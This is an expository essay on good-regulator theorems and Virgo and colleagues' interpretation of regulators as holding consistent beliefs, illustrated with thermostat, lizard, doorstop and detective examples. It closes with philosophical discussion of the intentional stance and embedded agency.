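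To find one for the thermostat, we can remove the good joint states that lead straight out of $G$. These are (on, 3), which leads to 4, and (off, 1), which leads to 0. The other four form a cycle:

$$(\text{on}, 1) \to (\text{on}, 2) \to (\text{off}, 3) \to (\text{off}, 2) \to (\text{on}, 1).$$

The cycle is the only regulating set, because a forward-closed set that contains one member of the cycle must contain them all.

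All six joint states outside the cycle enter it within two steps. The definition doesn't require them to, though the attraction assumption does. The four-phase controller whose bit flips at every step without feedback stays on target from only 4 of its 16 starting states, yet it is a good regulator in the new sense. If the goal is an upright pencil, a paperweight lying next to a pencil perfectly balanced on its tip is also a good regulator, because in a deterministic world the pencil never moves and their one joint state is a regulating set. The theorem applies very widely because it assumes so little, but an engineer would expect more of a "good" regulator.

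### Beliefs with permission to forget

A regulating set pairs each state of the agent with the environment states that can accompany it. The belief assigned to $m$ is the set of these environment states:

$$\psi(m) = \{x \in X : (m, x) \in R\}.$$

For the thermostat, $\psi(\text{on}) = \{1, 2\}$ and $\psi(\text{off}) = \{2, 3\}$. Someone who knew the system was in its cycle and saw only that the thermostat was on could conclude that the temperature was 1 or 2.

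To check whether these beliefs change as they should, Virgo and colleagues imagine a person who knows that the environment is in some set $B$, takes an action $a$ and receives a reading $y$. She can work out where each member of $B$ would have gone, and keep only the results that fit the reading:

$$\mathrm{update}(B, a, y) = \{x' : (x', y) = e(x, a) \text{ for some } x \in B\}.$$

For example, if she starts with {1, 2} and turns the heating on, the next temperature must be 2 or 3. A mid reading then leaves only {2}. For every possible reading, the table compares the exact posterior with the belief at the thermostat's next state.

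| State and belief | Reading | Exact posterior | Next state and belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| on, {1, 2} | low | empty | on, {1, 2} |
| on, {1, 2} | mid | {2} | on, {1, 2} |
| on, {1, 2} | high | {3} | off, {2, 3} |
| off, {2, 3} | low | {1} | on, {1, 2} |
| off, {2, 3} | mid | {2} | off, {2, 3} |
| off, {2, 3} | high | empty | off, {2, 3} |

The two never match. Whenever the reading is possible, the person would know the exact temperature, but the thermostat's next state always stands for two temperatures. The next belief is still true, though, because it contains the exact posterior. Virgo and colleagues therefore let the reasoner *forget*, meaning that after working out the exact posterior she may adopt any larger set that contains it. An interpretation map $\psi$ is a *consistent belief map* if

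$$\mathrm{update}(\psi(m), r(m), y) \subseteq \psi(u(m, y)) \quad \text{for every } m \text{ and } y.$$

This replaces the equality in the earlier consistency equation with an inclusion. If the assumed room is the real one, the thermostat must forget. Its state "on" can follow a low reading, when the exact posterior is {1}, or a mid reading, when it is {2}, and one state can't represent both exactly. To keep the exact posteriors and still switch at the same moments, a thermostat would need four states, one for each joint state in the cycle.

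In the two rows with an empty posterior, the reading is subjectively impossible, and the condition holds automatically because the empty set is contained in every set. Such readings occur when the thermostat starts outside its cycle. For example, from (on, 3) the room warms to 4 and the thermostat switches off, so the belief {2, 3} is false. The room then cools to 3, which produces another high reading. Under the belief {2, 3}, cooling could only have led to 1 or 2, so this reading is subjectively impossible, but the belief is true from then on. From each of the six starts outside the cycle, exactly one impossible reading occurs, at the step when the belief becomes true.

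Allowing the reasoner to forget weakens the condition considerably. If every state stands for "any temperature at all", the condition always holds, because the reasoner can forget everything after each reading. It also holds if every state stands for the empty set, which Virgo and colleagues call an absurd belief because no state of the environment satisfies it. The goal has to exclude these cases.

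### Lemma 3.2: closed sets and consistent beliefs are the same thing

The thermostat's beliefs passed the test because they came from a forward-closed set. Lemma 3.2 generalizes this. Let $R$ be any set of joint states, and define $\psi$ from it as above. Then $R$ is forward-closed if and only if $\psi$ is a consistent belief map for the environment $(X, e)$.

Suppose first that $R$ is forward-closed. Take a state $m$, a reading $y$ and any $x'$ in $\mathrm{update}(\psi(m), r(m), y)$. By the definition of the update, some $x$ in $\psi(m)$ satisfies $e(x, r(m)) = (x', y)$. Since $x$ is in $\psi(m)$, the pair $(m, x)$ is in $R$. This pair leads to $(u(m, y), x')$, which is also in $R$ because $R$ is forward-closed. So $x'$ is in $\psi(u(m, y))$, as the condition requires.

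Now suppose $\psi$ is consistent, and take any $(m, x)$ in $R$, so that $x$ is in $\psi(m)$. Let $(x', y) = e(x, r(m))$. Then $x'$ is in $\mathrm{update}(\psi(m), r(m), y)$ and, by consistency, also in $\psi(u(m, y))$. The next joint state $(u(m, y), x')$ is therefore in $R$, so $R$ is forward-closed.

Every way of assigning a set of environment states to each agent state comes from exactly one set of joint states. So for a given environment, the consistent belief maps correspond one to one to the forward-closed sets. The belief "any temperature at all" corresponds to the set of all ten joint states, and the absurd beliefs correspond to the empty set.

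The equivalence explains why the condition needs no probabilities, no target and no assumption about what the sensor reveals. Here, a belief is a constraint that links the agent's state to the environment's, and it is consistent if the dynamics never break it.

### Norms, and Theorem 3.4

To bring in the goal, the observer assigns each agent state $m$ a second set, $\phi(m)$, containing the environment states that would satisfy the goal while the agent is in $m$. Virgo and colleagues call $\phi$ the *normative map*. It expresses what should happen, so it doesn't have to obey any consistency condition. Given a good set, we define it as

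$$\phi(m) = \{x \in X : (m, x) \in G\}.$$

The thermostat has $\phi(\text{on}) = \phi(\text{off}) = \{1, 2, 3\}$.

An agent with a consistent belief map is a *subjective good regulator* if $\psi(m) \subseteq \phi(m)$ for every $m$, and $\psi(m)$ is non-empty for at least one $m$. In words, the agent's belief allows only environment states that satisfy its goal, and in at least one of the agent's states the belief isn't absurd. Because the beliefs are consistent, this remains true after every reading that the agent's belief allows. The thermostat qualifies, since {1, 2} and {2, 3} lie within {1, 2, 3}. An agent that believed any temperature was possible wouldn't, because its belief would include 0 and 4.

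Theorem 3.4 connects the two kinds of success. Take an environment $(X, e)$, a good set $G$ and any set $R$ of joint states, and define $\psi$ from $R$ and $\phi$ from $G$ as above. Then $R$ is a regulating set exactly when these two maps make the agent a subjective good regulator whose assumed model is $(X, e)$. The proof matches the parts of the two definitions:

- $R$ is forward-closed exactly when $\psi$ is a consistent belief map, by Lemma 3.2.
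- $R$ is non-empty exactly when some $\psi(m)$ is non-empty, because a member $(m, x)$ of $R$ is the same thing as a member $x$ of $\psi(m)$.
- $R$ lies within $G$ exactly when $\psi(m)$ lies within $\phi(m)$ for every $m$.

Virgo and colleagues admit that the two maps are just $R$ and $G$ "in disguise", so the theorem reveals no mechanism in the thermostat that was absent from the description of its dynamics. Its content is in Lemma 3.2, which shows that a condition they motivated by asking how a person should reason is also the condition for staying inside a set.

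The equivalence holds only when the assumed model and the environment are the same. Suppose the heating element burns out, so that the room cools in every step whether the thermostat is on or off. The temperature drops to 0 and stays there. An observer who still assumes the working room can assign the same beliefs as before, and the thermostat remains a subjective good regulator of that room, even though it fails to regulate the real one. The belief assigned to "on" is still that the temperature is 1 or 2, when it is actually 0, and every further reading is subjectively impossible.

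### Informative beliefs without a copy

The thermostat's beliefs are informative, because "on" rules out 3 and "off" rules out 1. But the thermostat is not a control-theoretic model of the room or of the whole system.

In the terms of the internal model principle, the room is the plant, the thermostat is the controller, and the environment never changes. The attraction assumption holds because every starting state leads into the cycle. But within the cycle, "on" is followed by "on" when the room is at 1 and by "off" when it is at 2. The thermostat's next state is therefore not a function of its current state alone, so the autonomy assumption fails and Theorem II.13 doesn't apply.

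No other choice of map would help. With its sensor connected, the thermostat has inputs, so it can't model the autonomous whole, because only an autonomous system can do that. It can't model the room alone either. The room accepts two inputs in any state, heating and cooling, while the thermostat accepts three readings, so no translation from the room's inputs to the thermostat's could be surjective.

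The cycle of four does have a two-state model. As with the four-phase counter, the two states must alternate at every step, so the model must group the joint states by whether the temperature is odd or even. The thermostat instead groups them by whether it is on or off, which is the same division as "early" and "late", the one that failed for the counter.

The beliefs also overlap, because 2 belongs to both. Disjoint beliefs, such as those in Theorem IV.5, could not represent this room, because at 2 the thermostat may be on or off, depending on whether the room is warming or cooling.

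The interpretation still holds in this case when noise is added. Suppose the room is sluggish, so that in any step it may either change by 1 as before or stay where it is. From (on, 1) it may then stay at 1, which gives a low reading and leaves the thermostat on, or warm to 2. From (on, 2) it may stay at 2, or warm to 3 and switch the thermostat off. The two cases with the thermostat off mirror these, so every possible next state is still in $R$ and the beliefs {1, 2} and {2, 3} still work. Baltieri and colleagues gave random disturbances within a tolerated range as the case that violates the autonomy assumption. Virgo and colleagues prove their theorem for deterministic systems but expect it to extend straightforwardly to systems with several possible next states. They find an extension with probabilities less obvious.

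### An agent that regulates itself

Animals mostly regulate their own bodies rather than their surroundings. In the theorem, the belief is about the environment even then.

Suppose a lizard crosses between the sunny and shaded sides of a rock at every step. Its body temperature, which lies between 0 and 3, rises by 1 on the sunny side and falls by 1 on the shaded side. The lizard's state is its body temperature, and the environment's state is the side the lizard is on, since Virgo and colleagues allow the environment to include the agent's position. The goal is a body temperature of 1 or 2, on either side.

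If the lizard is at 1 in the shade, it crosses into the sun and warms to 2, then crosses back and cools to 1. If it is at 1 in the sun, it crosses into the shade and cools to 0. If it is at 2 in the shade, it crosses into the sun and warms to 3. So the only regulating set is {(1, shade), (2, sun)}. A body temperature of 1 stands for the belief that the lizard is in the shade, and 2 for the belief that it is in the sun, although the goal doesn't mention sun or shade. The normative map gives {sun, shade} for 1 and 2. For 0 and 3 it gives the empty set, because the lizard should never be at those temperatures, wherever it is.

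Under a different strategy, the lizard's beliefs depend on which regulating set is chosen. Suppose the lizard goes to the sun, or stays there, when its temperature is 1, and goes to the shade, or stays there, when its temperature is 2. Its temperature then alternates between 1 and 2 whether it starts in the sun or the shade, so all four joint states with those temperatures form a regulating set. With that set, both temperatures stand for {sun, shade}, so the beliefs are uninformative. But {(1, shade), (2, sun)} is still a regulating set, and it gives the same informative beliefs as before.

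Virgo and colleagues point out that if any regulating set exists, a largest one does too, because the union of all regulating sets is itself a regulating set. An observer may prefer a smaller set, for instance because it is easier to prove closed. The largest set gives the least informative beliefs, since adding joint states can only add possibilities.

### Copies as a special case, and what the blurring did

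With the new condition, every control-theoretic model still gives a belief reading, and the environment no longer has to be blurred.

Suppose that an autonomous system $M$ models an autonomous system $X$ through a surjective map $\mu: X \to M$. To fit the present set-up, give the agent a single action and let the environment send the same reading every time. Let the belief at $m$ be the fibre $\mu^{-1}(m)$, and let the assumed model be $X$ with its true rule. As the proof of Proposition IV.2 showed, the true next state of every $x$ in this fibre lies in the fibre of $\mathrm{upd}_M(m)$. Hence

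$$\{\mathrm{upd}_X(x) : x \in \mu^{-1}(m)\} \subseteq \mu^{-1}(\mathrm{upd}_M(m)),$$

which is the condition for a consistent belief map. Surjectivity ensures only that no belief is empty.

The proof also works if the reading reveals the environment's present state, as it does in Theorem IV.5. Each reading then leaves a posterior with one member, which lies in the same fibre. When the four-phase controller is in state 0, an observer who sees phase 2 can infer that phase 3 comes next. But the controller's next state stands for {1, 3}, so she has to forget which odd phase it is.

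In Theorem IV.5, the blurred rule produced the same belief by moving the loss of information into the environment. If the reasoner forgets instead, the assumed environment keeps its true rule and never produces the impossible history 0, 1, 0, 1, 0. The disturbance that fades from strong to weak to none also no longer has to be able to grow back, because the reasoner can forget after each step that "strong" has been ruled out.

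Blurring can also be made to work for the thermostat, but only by assuming a room in which heating from 1 produces a "mid" reading and leaves the temperature at either 1 or 2. The real sensor never reads "mid" at 1, so it seems more natural to assume the real room and a forgetful reasoner.

The converse still fails. A consistent belief map comes from a control-theoretic model of the environment only if every environment state belongs to exactly one belief, because otherwise the beliefs don't define a function from environment states to agent states. The thermostat's two beliefs both contain the temperature 2, and neither contains 0 or 4. Even if we dropped 0 and 4 from the environment, both beliefs would still contain 2.

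### A guarded comparison with the free energy principle

Virgo and colleagues say their work arose partly from an effort to remove approximations and technical assumptions from Friston's *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019). They see some resemblance between their interpretation map and the "synchronisation map" in that version of the free energy principle and in a later one. In *Bayesian Mechanics for Stationary Processes* (2021), Da Costa, Friston and colleagues divide the world into internal states, external states and a boundary between them, such as a cell membrane. They assume that the boundary is a *Markov blanket*, meaning that internal and external states are statistically independent once the boundary's state is known. They also assume that the joint state has a normal distribution that doesn't change over time. Each boundary state then has an expected internal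 state and an expected external state, and the synchronisation map sends the expected internal state to the expected external one. This map exists if boundary states with the same expected internal state always have the same expected external state. In a three-variable example from the paper, the formulas make both expectations equal to minus half the boundary's value.

In that argument a stationary distribution links internal states to external ones, much as a forward-closed set does in Lemma 3.2. But a synchronisation map gives a single expected state, whereas $\psi$ gives the set of states that remain possible. Virgo and colleagues say they don't know whether the two results are precisely related.

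The assumptions they avoid have caused difficulties for the free energy principle. In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) found that in weakly coupled linear systems, the Markov blanket and a further condition on the system's flow hold at the same time only in a very narrow range of cases, which require a symmetry between perception and action that is highly unusual in living things. *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (2020) concludes that a central lemma in one derivation is wrong when taken at face value. Theorem 3.4 needs neither a Markov blanket nor a stationary distribution, but it also proves less, since it contains no probabilities and no quantity that the agent's states could be shown to minimize.

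Both approaches treat inside and outside almost symmetrically. According to *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022), one can switch the labels "internal" and "external" and say equally well that external states track internal ones. A regulating set can also be read backwards, so that a room at 1 stands for "on", a room at 3 for "off", and a room at 2 for either. Virgo and colleagues acknowledge this symmetry in their definition of regulation and say that the observer decides which side to treat as the agent.

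### The four theorems compared

The table sets Theorem 3.4 beside the three earlier results. "Converse" asks whether the conclusion is enough to recover the assumptions.

| Theorem | Assumptions | What is modelled | Use of observations | Does the converse hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hepburn and Wonham (Theorem II.15) | Components, attraction, autonomy, uniqueness | The environment, through a copy | None on target | No. An idle bit in the plant violates uniqueness but leaves the copy intact. |
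| Theorem II.13 | Components, attraction, autonomy | The whole system, including the controller, through a copy | None on target | No. A controller can model a closed set of disastrous states. |
| Theorem IV.5 | One autonomous system models another | The modelled system with a blurred rule, through beliefs | Present but ignored | No. An idle bit in the controller allows beliefs that no copy produces. |
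| Theorem 3.4 | A regulating set exists | The environment with its true rule, through beliefs that may forget | Can change the belief | Yes, if the assumed model is the environment itself. |

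## How much of the model lies in the regulator and how much in the observer

By Theorem 3.4, an observer can attribute beliefs to a thermostat, a lizard and even a paperweight beside a balanced pencil. Virgo and colleagues treat a model as part of a stance that an observer may take towards a system, and they don't claim to have discovered anything hidden inside these things. But whether the system's dynamics permit that stance is a fact about the system, so an observer can be wrong about it.

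### The stance and the pattern

The philosopher Daniel Dennett uses the term *intentional stance* for predicting and explaining something's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. Someone who thinks "it wants my queen" while playing against a chess computer is taking this stance, and she will probably predict its next move better than she could from its wiring diagram.

Philosophers disagree about how much this commits her to. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the stance as a pragmatic strategy that implies nothing about what the system really is. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues the opposite, that the usefulness of ascribing agency to a system is good evidence that the system is an agent. Virgo and colleagues take a position in between, holding that the beliefs belong to the observer as much as to the agent, but that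 the patterns that make an interpretation possible are a real property of the system. For this they cite Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991), in which a pattern is real, roughly, if it allows a description shorter than a list of all the details.

The observer's role blurs Seth and Tsakiris's distinction between being a model and having one. Virgo and colleagues say the agent has a model because its states stand for something like priors. They admit that it might be just as accurate to say the agent is a model, since an observer supplies the priors.

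The control theorists' copy of the environment is no more internal to the regulator than the Bayesian belief is. Baltieri and colleagues point out that a model in this sense is a map between two systems, so it exists outside both, in a designer's or theorist's description. They contrast it with an explicit internal model, a mechanism inside the system. A chart stored in a ship's navigation computer is one example, and an engineer could remove it. None of the theorems implies that a regulator contains such a mechanism.

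Virgo and colleagues list three choices that the observer makes: which system to treat as the agent, what its goal is, and how it is supposed to be achieving that goal. The third is the choice of a regulating set. In the four-phase example, suppose the observer treats the controller bit as the agent and "the plant stays at 0" as its goal. Of the 65,536 subsets of the 16 joint states, only the cycle of four states is a regulating set, so the first two choices determine the third, as long as the observer assumes the real environment. The lizard that seeks sun or shade according to its temperature has four regulating sets, so there the observer still has to choose one.

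### Is the theorem only a change of notation?

By rewriting the regulating set as a function, Theorem 3.4 separates whether the agent's states change as a reasoner's beliefs should, given an assumed environment, from whether that environment is the real one. A critic could object that the theorem only rewrites the set, and Virgo and colleagues don't deny this. When the heating element burned out, the agent's states still changed as they should under the assumed environment, but that environment was no longer the real one. We can't describe this with a regulating set for the real room, because none exists after the failure.

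The objection does show that the beliefs can't explain the regulator's success. It would be circular to say that the thermostat keeps the room comfortable because it believes the temperature is 1 or 2, since we derived that belief from the room staying comfortable. Virgo and colleagues say that their models arise from the dynamics rather than being invoked to explain them.

They also reject a practical conclusion that Conant and Ashby drew from their theorem, that the only sensible way to design a regulator is to build a model first. Theorem 3.4 does not support this advice, because we needed a thermostat that already worked in order to find its beliefs.

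### The doorstop and the detective

Another objection is that a theorem is uninformative if it attributes a model to everything. Virgo and colleagues raise this themselves with the example of a doorstop, whose job is to hold a door open. It has one state, one action and one possible sensor reading. Its environment can be as complicated as we like, and the regulating set is a set of environment states in which the door stays open. The doorstop "believes" that the environment is in one of these states, and it keeps this belief after every step, which is consistent because the environment never leaves the set.

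They accept the result but add that taking this interpretation seriously isn't necessarily a good idea. They reply that any theorem about every good regulator has to account for doorstops somehow, and theirs does so by allowing trivial models. It accounts in the same way for the robots and simulated creatures from artificial life research that perform their tasks with no apparent model.

At the other extreme they put a detective, who questions witnesses and eliminates suspects. We can check their claim on a small case. Suppose Ann, Bob or Cleo has stolen a painting, and only the thief lacks an alibi. The detective first asks about Ann. If Ann has no alibi, the detective names her. Otherwise she writes "Ann cleared" and asks about Bob. If Bob has no alibi, she names him. Otherwise she names Cleo. Her goal is to never name an innocent person.

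In the largest regulating set, the blank notebook is paired with all three possible thieves. The note "Ann cleared" is paired only with Bob and Cleo, because if Ann were the thief, the detective would find that Bob had an alibi and wrongly name Cleo. Each accusation is paired only with the person it names. The detective's belief therefore narrows from {Ann, Bob, Cleo} to {Bob, Cleo} and then to one person, which matches what we would ordinarily say she knows.

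A sign that permanently reads "Ann did it" is a good regulator if Ann is the thief, because it never names an innocent person. Its belief is as specific as a belief can be, but its model is trivial because no evidence could change that belief. According to Virgo and colleagues, the detective's model is nontrivial because she is highly *intertwined* with her environment, meaning that her success depends on complex feedback between her own state and the state of the world. They do not define the term formally.

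A doorstop's model is trivial because the doorstop has only one state. The trivial model of Baltieri and colleagues is different, because it comes from a system that splits into two parts that never influence each other. A clock on the wall of the thermostat's room is an example. It has many states but no connection to the rest of the room. It is still a control-theoretic model of everything in the room, since its next state depends only on its present one. The fibre of "three o'clock" combines that reading with every possible state of the thermostat and the air, so the belief about the clock changes all day while the belief about the rest of the room stays the same.

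Even unconnected systems can yield informative beliefs if the observer picks the right set of joint states. Suppose two clocks run at the same speed and happen to agree. The joint states in which they agree form a forward-closed set. With that set, "three o'clock" on the first clock stands for the belief that the second clock also shows three. If the observer had included all combinations of times, the first clock would give no information about the second. The information is correct, but it comes from whoever set the clocks and from the observer who knows that they agree.

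### One machine, several beliefs

The difference counter has infinitely many consistent interpretations. Because its state $k = 1$ can stand for a probability of 0.75 or 0.9, a sceptic may say that it stands for neither and that the machine has no determinate belief.

The machine's dynamics can't single out one interpretation, but Virgo and colleagues (2021) leave open whether the wider context could, for example if a designer intended one interpretation or evolution selected for it. They also stress that whether a given interpretation is consistent is an empirical question, because it depends on how the machine's states change, which we can measure.

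The machine does limit the possible interpretations, however. A +1 followed by a −1 returns the difference counter to its earlier state, so every interpretation must assign the same belief before and after the pair. The tally ends up in a new state, so an interpretation may treat the same pair as evidence that the coin is close to fair. The observer decides what the differences between states represent, but the machine determines which input histories lead to different states.

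Human beliefs aren't fully determinate either. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that many attributions of belief can predict the same behaviour in the situations we care about, and that there may be no fact about which one is right. Its example is a person who has forgotten her keycard and says she left it at home. She may have no answer if asked whether she believed it was in the bedroom or in the cupboard, but we would still say she had a belief about the keycard.

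The two readings of the tally differ more seriously than that, because they assign different probabilities to the next input. If the machine placed bets on its inputs and we knew that it wanted to win, we could check which reading fitted its bets. The same paper gives the example of a dog: we can infer what the dog believes about unattended food because we know that it wants the food. Behaviour leaves far more possibilities open when both the goals and the beliefs are unknown, and for a regulator the observer chooses the goal as well as the reading.

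The objection is correct if it means that a machine considered on its own has no single belief. But Virgo and colleagues claim only that beliefs can be attributed to a thermostat consistently, not that they have discovered its true beliefs, so the objection doesn't refute their claim.

### Beliefs that are false

A consistent interpretation can assign false beliefs, as the tally and the difference counter showed. Although a model that is wrong about everything is hardly a model of anything, allowing false beliefs is not a defect, because an interpretation that assigned only true beliefs couldn't describe a mistake.

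Theorem 3.4 restores a conditional link with reality. If an agent can regulate when placed in a certain environment, then it has an interpretation whose assumed model is that environment, even if the agent isn't there now. For example, the clockwork of the harbour gate isn't regulating anything while it runs on a workbench, but we can still say that "shut" stands for high tide, because in the harbour the gate would keep the basin from flooding.

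This reply doesn't settle whether, when an interpretation makes a machine's beliefs false, the machine is wrong or the observer has chosen a bad interpretation. We wouldn't call a desk lamp wrong about the weather just because someone had interpreted it as having beliefs about the weather. To call a machine mistaken, we need some reason to choose the assumed environment other than that it satisfies the equation, such as what the machine was built for. Virgo and colleagues (2021) suggest that an important idea behind the free energy principle may be that the best model is the one closest to the true environment. If we always followed that rule, a machine could still be wrong about the present state of its environment, but hardly ever about how the environment works.

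### Could a rock have beliefs?

An older debate in the philosophy of mind raises a similar worry about computation. In *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary open physical system realizes every finite automaton. John Searle similarly argued that we could interpret any physical system as carrying out any computation. *Why everything doesn't realize every computation* explains that if every system carries out every computation, saying that a brain computes does not distinguish thinking beings from inert matter.

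The argument uses what Schweizer calls a simple mapping between formalism and physical structure. A rock warming in the morning sun, for example, is in a different physical state at every moment. We can label its successive states 0, 1, 2, 3, 0, 1 and so on. Under these labels the rock follows the rule of the four-phase counter, and under others it would follow the rule of some other automaton.

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replied that Putnam's argument fails because a system must meet a very strong constraint to implement a particular automaton. The labels must also be right for what the system *would* have done from other states or with other inputs, but the rock's labels cover only what actually happened. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, answered Chalmers with a more modest version of Putnam's claim, that over a finite period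 every open system goes through the same sequence of states as an automaton executing a program. Shagrir argues that even the available theories of implementation allow one system to implement several complex automata at once.

The same trick works for beliefs in the case of the rock. Its successive states can stand for certainty that the phase is 0, then 1, then 2, and so on. Each belief follows correctly from the one before, so the interpretation is consistent. The consistency condition rules out almost no interpretations of a system that receives no readings and never returns to an earlier state.

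The four-phase controller does return to earlier states, which is why the following reading fails. Suppose that, in the real four-phase environment, the controller's state 0 means certainty of phase 0 and its state 1 means certainty of phase 1. The controller is on target, so it flips at every step. At the first step, phase 0 leads to phase 1 and the controller moves from state 0 to state 1, as the reading requires. At the second step, phase 1 leads to phase 2, so the next belief must include phase 2, but the controller goes back to state 0, which means certainty of phase 0. Allowing the reasoner to forget doesn't help, because a reasoner who forgets may add possibilities but may not drop the true one.

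We can also count how many readings survive. There are 16 sets of phases, including the empty one, so there are 16 × 16 = 256 ways to assign a set to each of the two states. The possibilities in state 0 must still be there after two steps, when each phase has advanced by two. If a set contains phase 0, it must therefore also contain phase 2, and the same goes for phases 1 and 3. Only four assignments satisfy the condition:

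| State 0 stands for | State 1 stands for | Kind of belief |
|---|---|---|
| {0, 2} | {1, 3} | Informative |
| {1, 3} | {0, 2} | Informative |
| {0, 1, 2, 3} | {0, 1, 2, 3} | Trivial |
| no phase | no phase | Absurd |

If the controller has informative beliefs about the four-phase environment, they can only be about whether the phase is even or odd, and no observer can change that. The first informative assignment is true for the original plant, and the second for the inverted one. The observer still decides how many phases the environment has. If the observer chose only two, the failed reading would be consistent, but it would apply to a different environment.

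Like Chalmers's requirement, Virgo and colleagues' condition also covers every state and every reading, including those that never occur. The one exception is that it requires nothing after a subjectively impossible reading.

### Goals and beliefs from behaviour alone

All these interpretations start from a machine's internal states. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) use only a system's behaviour, meaning the probability of each action after any sequence of readings and actions. A theorist who knows this behaviour proposes a *teleo-environment*, a hypothetical environment that responds to the system's actions with readings and also produces a success signal, which the system may not be able to see. If no other behaviour would have a better chance of at least one success there, the theorist may attribute to the system the beliefs and the goal that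 this environment represents.

If the evidence is behaviour alone, two thermostats that behave identically but have different circuits receive the same attributions, whereas an interpretation map could assign them different beliefs. *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, the mathematical companion paper, describes this choice of evidence as the main departure from the earlier work.

The attributed beliefs don't always change as an ordinary Bayesian's would. In an example from McGregor and colleagues, an agent has two steps in which to succeed at least once. In the first step, it either succeeds and enters environment X or fails and enters environment Y, and it can't tell which one it is in. In the second step, action A brings success in X and action B brings success in Y. If the agent enters X with probability 0.9, an ordinary Bayesian would bet on X and choose A. But an agent in X has already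 succeeded, so the second action only matters in Y. Choosing A gives a total chance of 0.9, while choosing B gives 0.9 + 0.1 = 1. The best agent therefore chooses B and behaves as if it were certain of being in Y.

If a system is optimal for one teleo-environment, then after each step it is optimal for an updated one. The update takes account of the reading and the action, and also assumes that success has not yet occurred, whether or not it has. McGregor and colleagues call this *value-laden filtering*. They also show how to construct an alternative attribution, in which success can happen only once, that updates by ordinary filtering. Whether a system follows Bayes' rule in its usual form therefore depends partly on which attribution the theorist prefers.

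The doorstop problem returns here. Every system is optimal for some teleo-environment, such as one in which it succeeds whatever it does. If its behaviour is deterministic, there is also a teleo-environment for which only that behaviour is optimal, namely one in which any deviation makes success impossible. The same construction applies to a falling stone. McGregor and colleagues call the result a no-go theorem "in a sense", because it undermines the hope of recognizing agents by some special feature of their behaviour.

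They regard the variety of attributions as a strength, because the intentional stance is optional and can be taken in more than one way. But they count it as a limitation that their framework can't determine which attributions are better. Dennett thought the stance is far more productive for some systems than for others, and the formalism doesn't capture that difference.

McGregor and colleagues suspect that the answer has to do with limited resources. In a simple version of the absent-minded driver puzzle, a driver has to take the second of two identical exits but can't remember whether he has passed the first. If he always exits, he leaves too early, and if he never exits, he misses both. His best policy is to exit with probability one half each time, which succeeds a quarter of the time. They find that for a driver with this memory limit, no attribution updates by value-laden filtering.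 Limits on memory can therefore rule out attributions that would otherwise be available, though they say they have only started to study this.

### What a measure of non-triviality would have to capture

Virgo and colleagues suggest scoring the observer's choices, so that one could count as better than another, but they don't propose a measure. The examples suggest what such a measure would need to do.

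An obvious candidate is the amount of information that the agent's state gives about the environment's. On the thermostat's cycle, the temperature is 1, 2, 3, 2, so its entropy is 1.5 bits. Once we know whether the thermostat is on, two equally frequent temperatures remain, which is 1 bit. The thermostat's state therefore carries 0.5 bits about the temperature. For the four-phase controller, the same calculation gives 2 − 1 = 1 bit, and for the doorstop it gives 0. (These figures use the frequency of each state on the cycle, which a possibilistic belief doesn't contain.)

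The doorstop ranks last, as it should. But the four-phase controller ranks above the thermostat, although it doesn't use its sensor when on target, and two clocks that happen to agree would score higher than either. A measure of intertwinedness should also consider how much the readings contribute. When the thermostat is on, it is equally likely to be on or off after the next step, and the reading decides which, so the reading contributes 1 bit per step. When the four-phase controller is on target, the reading contributes 0 bits because the next state is already certain.

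We can't tell from either number how the agreement between agent and environment came about, or whether it would survive a disturbance, but we can test this by interfering. If we flip the four-phase controller's bit by hand, the error signal restores the right parity within two steps. If we do the same to a controller without feedback, or move one of the two clocks forward by an hour, the agreement never returns. The controllers with and without feedback behave identically while on target, so a measure computed only on the regulating set would miss the difference.

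A measure must also count the work the observer does in translating states into beliefs. Suppose a machine only stores every reading in order. For any assumed model and any prior, we can let each record stand for the correct posterior given that record. This interpretation is consistent by construction, so we can read the machine as reasoning about the weather or the stock market without changing its mechanism. All the inference takes place in the interpretation map, and the machine only stores readings. The tally, by contrast, reduces a long sequence to two numbers, and the formula that turns them into a belief stays the same however long the sequence gets.

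We can express this with Dennett's idea of a real pattern. Attributing beliefs to a system is worthwhile if it shortens the description of what the system does, even after counting the length of the translation. The doorstop fails this test because its behaviour is already easy to describe. The recording machine fails because the translation is as complicated as the inference it is supposed to reveal.

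## What this says about world models in agents that are part of their world

A thermostat is part of the room it regulates, but the theorems so far assume an outside observer who distinguishes the regulator from its environment. In *Embedded Agency* (2020), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant ask what happens to theories of rational action when there is no such observer. They contrast Alexei, who plays a video game through a screen and buttons, with Emmy, who acts in the real world and is made of the same material as everything else in it.

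Alexei can keep a complete model of the game in his head because his head is not part of the game. He has a fixed list of possible moves, and nothing in the game can change how he thinks. Emmy is smaller than her world, so her model has to leave things out. A complete model would also have to include Emmy herself, and the world can injure or alter her. Demski and Garrabrant argue that the standard theories describe agents like Alexei. Their main example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a learning agent. AIXI considers every computable environment but is itself uncomputable, so none of those environments could contain it.

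### A copy that includes the copier

In a finite world, Emmy has too few states to hold a full copy of the world, herself included. If she has 10 possible states and the rest of the world has 1,000, there are 10,000 joint states, and her 10 states can't represent each one separately. She could do that only if the rest of the world had a single state.

Theorem II.13 is consistent with this, even though its controller models a system that contains the controller, because the model can leave out detail and covers only the joint states that remain once the system has settled. If few enough remain, the model can be exact. For example, suppose the four-phase environment had only two phases, with the same plant and controller. There would be eight joint states, but the settled system would alternate between $(0,0,0)$ and $(1,0,1)$. The controller bit would then identify the whole joint state, including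 the controller's own.

A part can be an exact copy of the whole as long as the whole repeats a short cycle. An engineer can sometimes arrange this for a machine, but Emmy's situation isn't like that.

The theorem also does not address reasoning about oneself. The controller represents its own state only by being in it, and Emmy needs more than that to decide anything. She has to compare what would happen under different actions, although she will take only one. The settled four-phase system contains no such comparison. From $(1,0,1)$ the controller bit goes to 0, and the model does not cover $(2,0,1)$, the joint state in which the bit would have stayed at 1.

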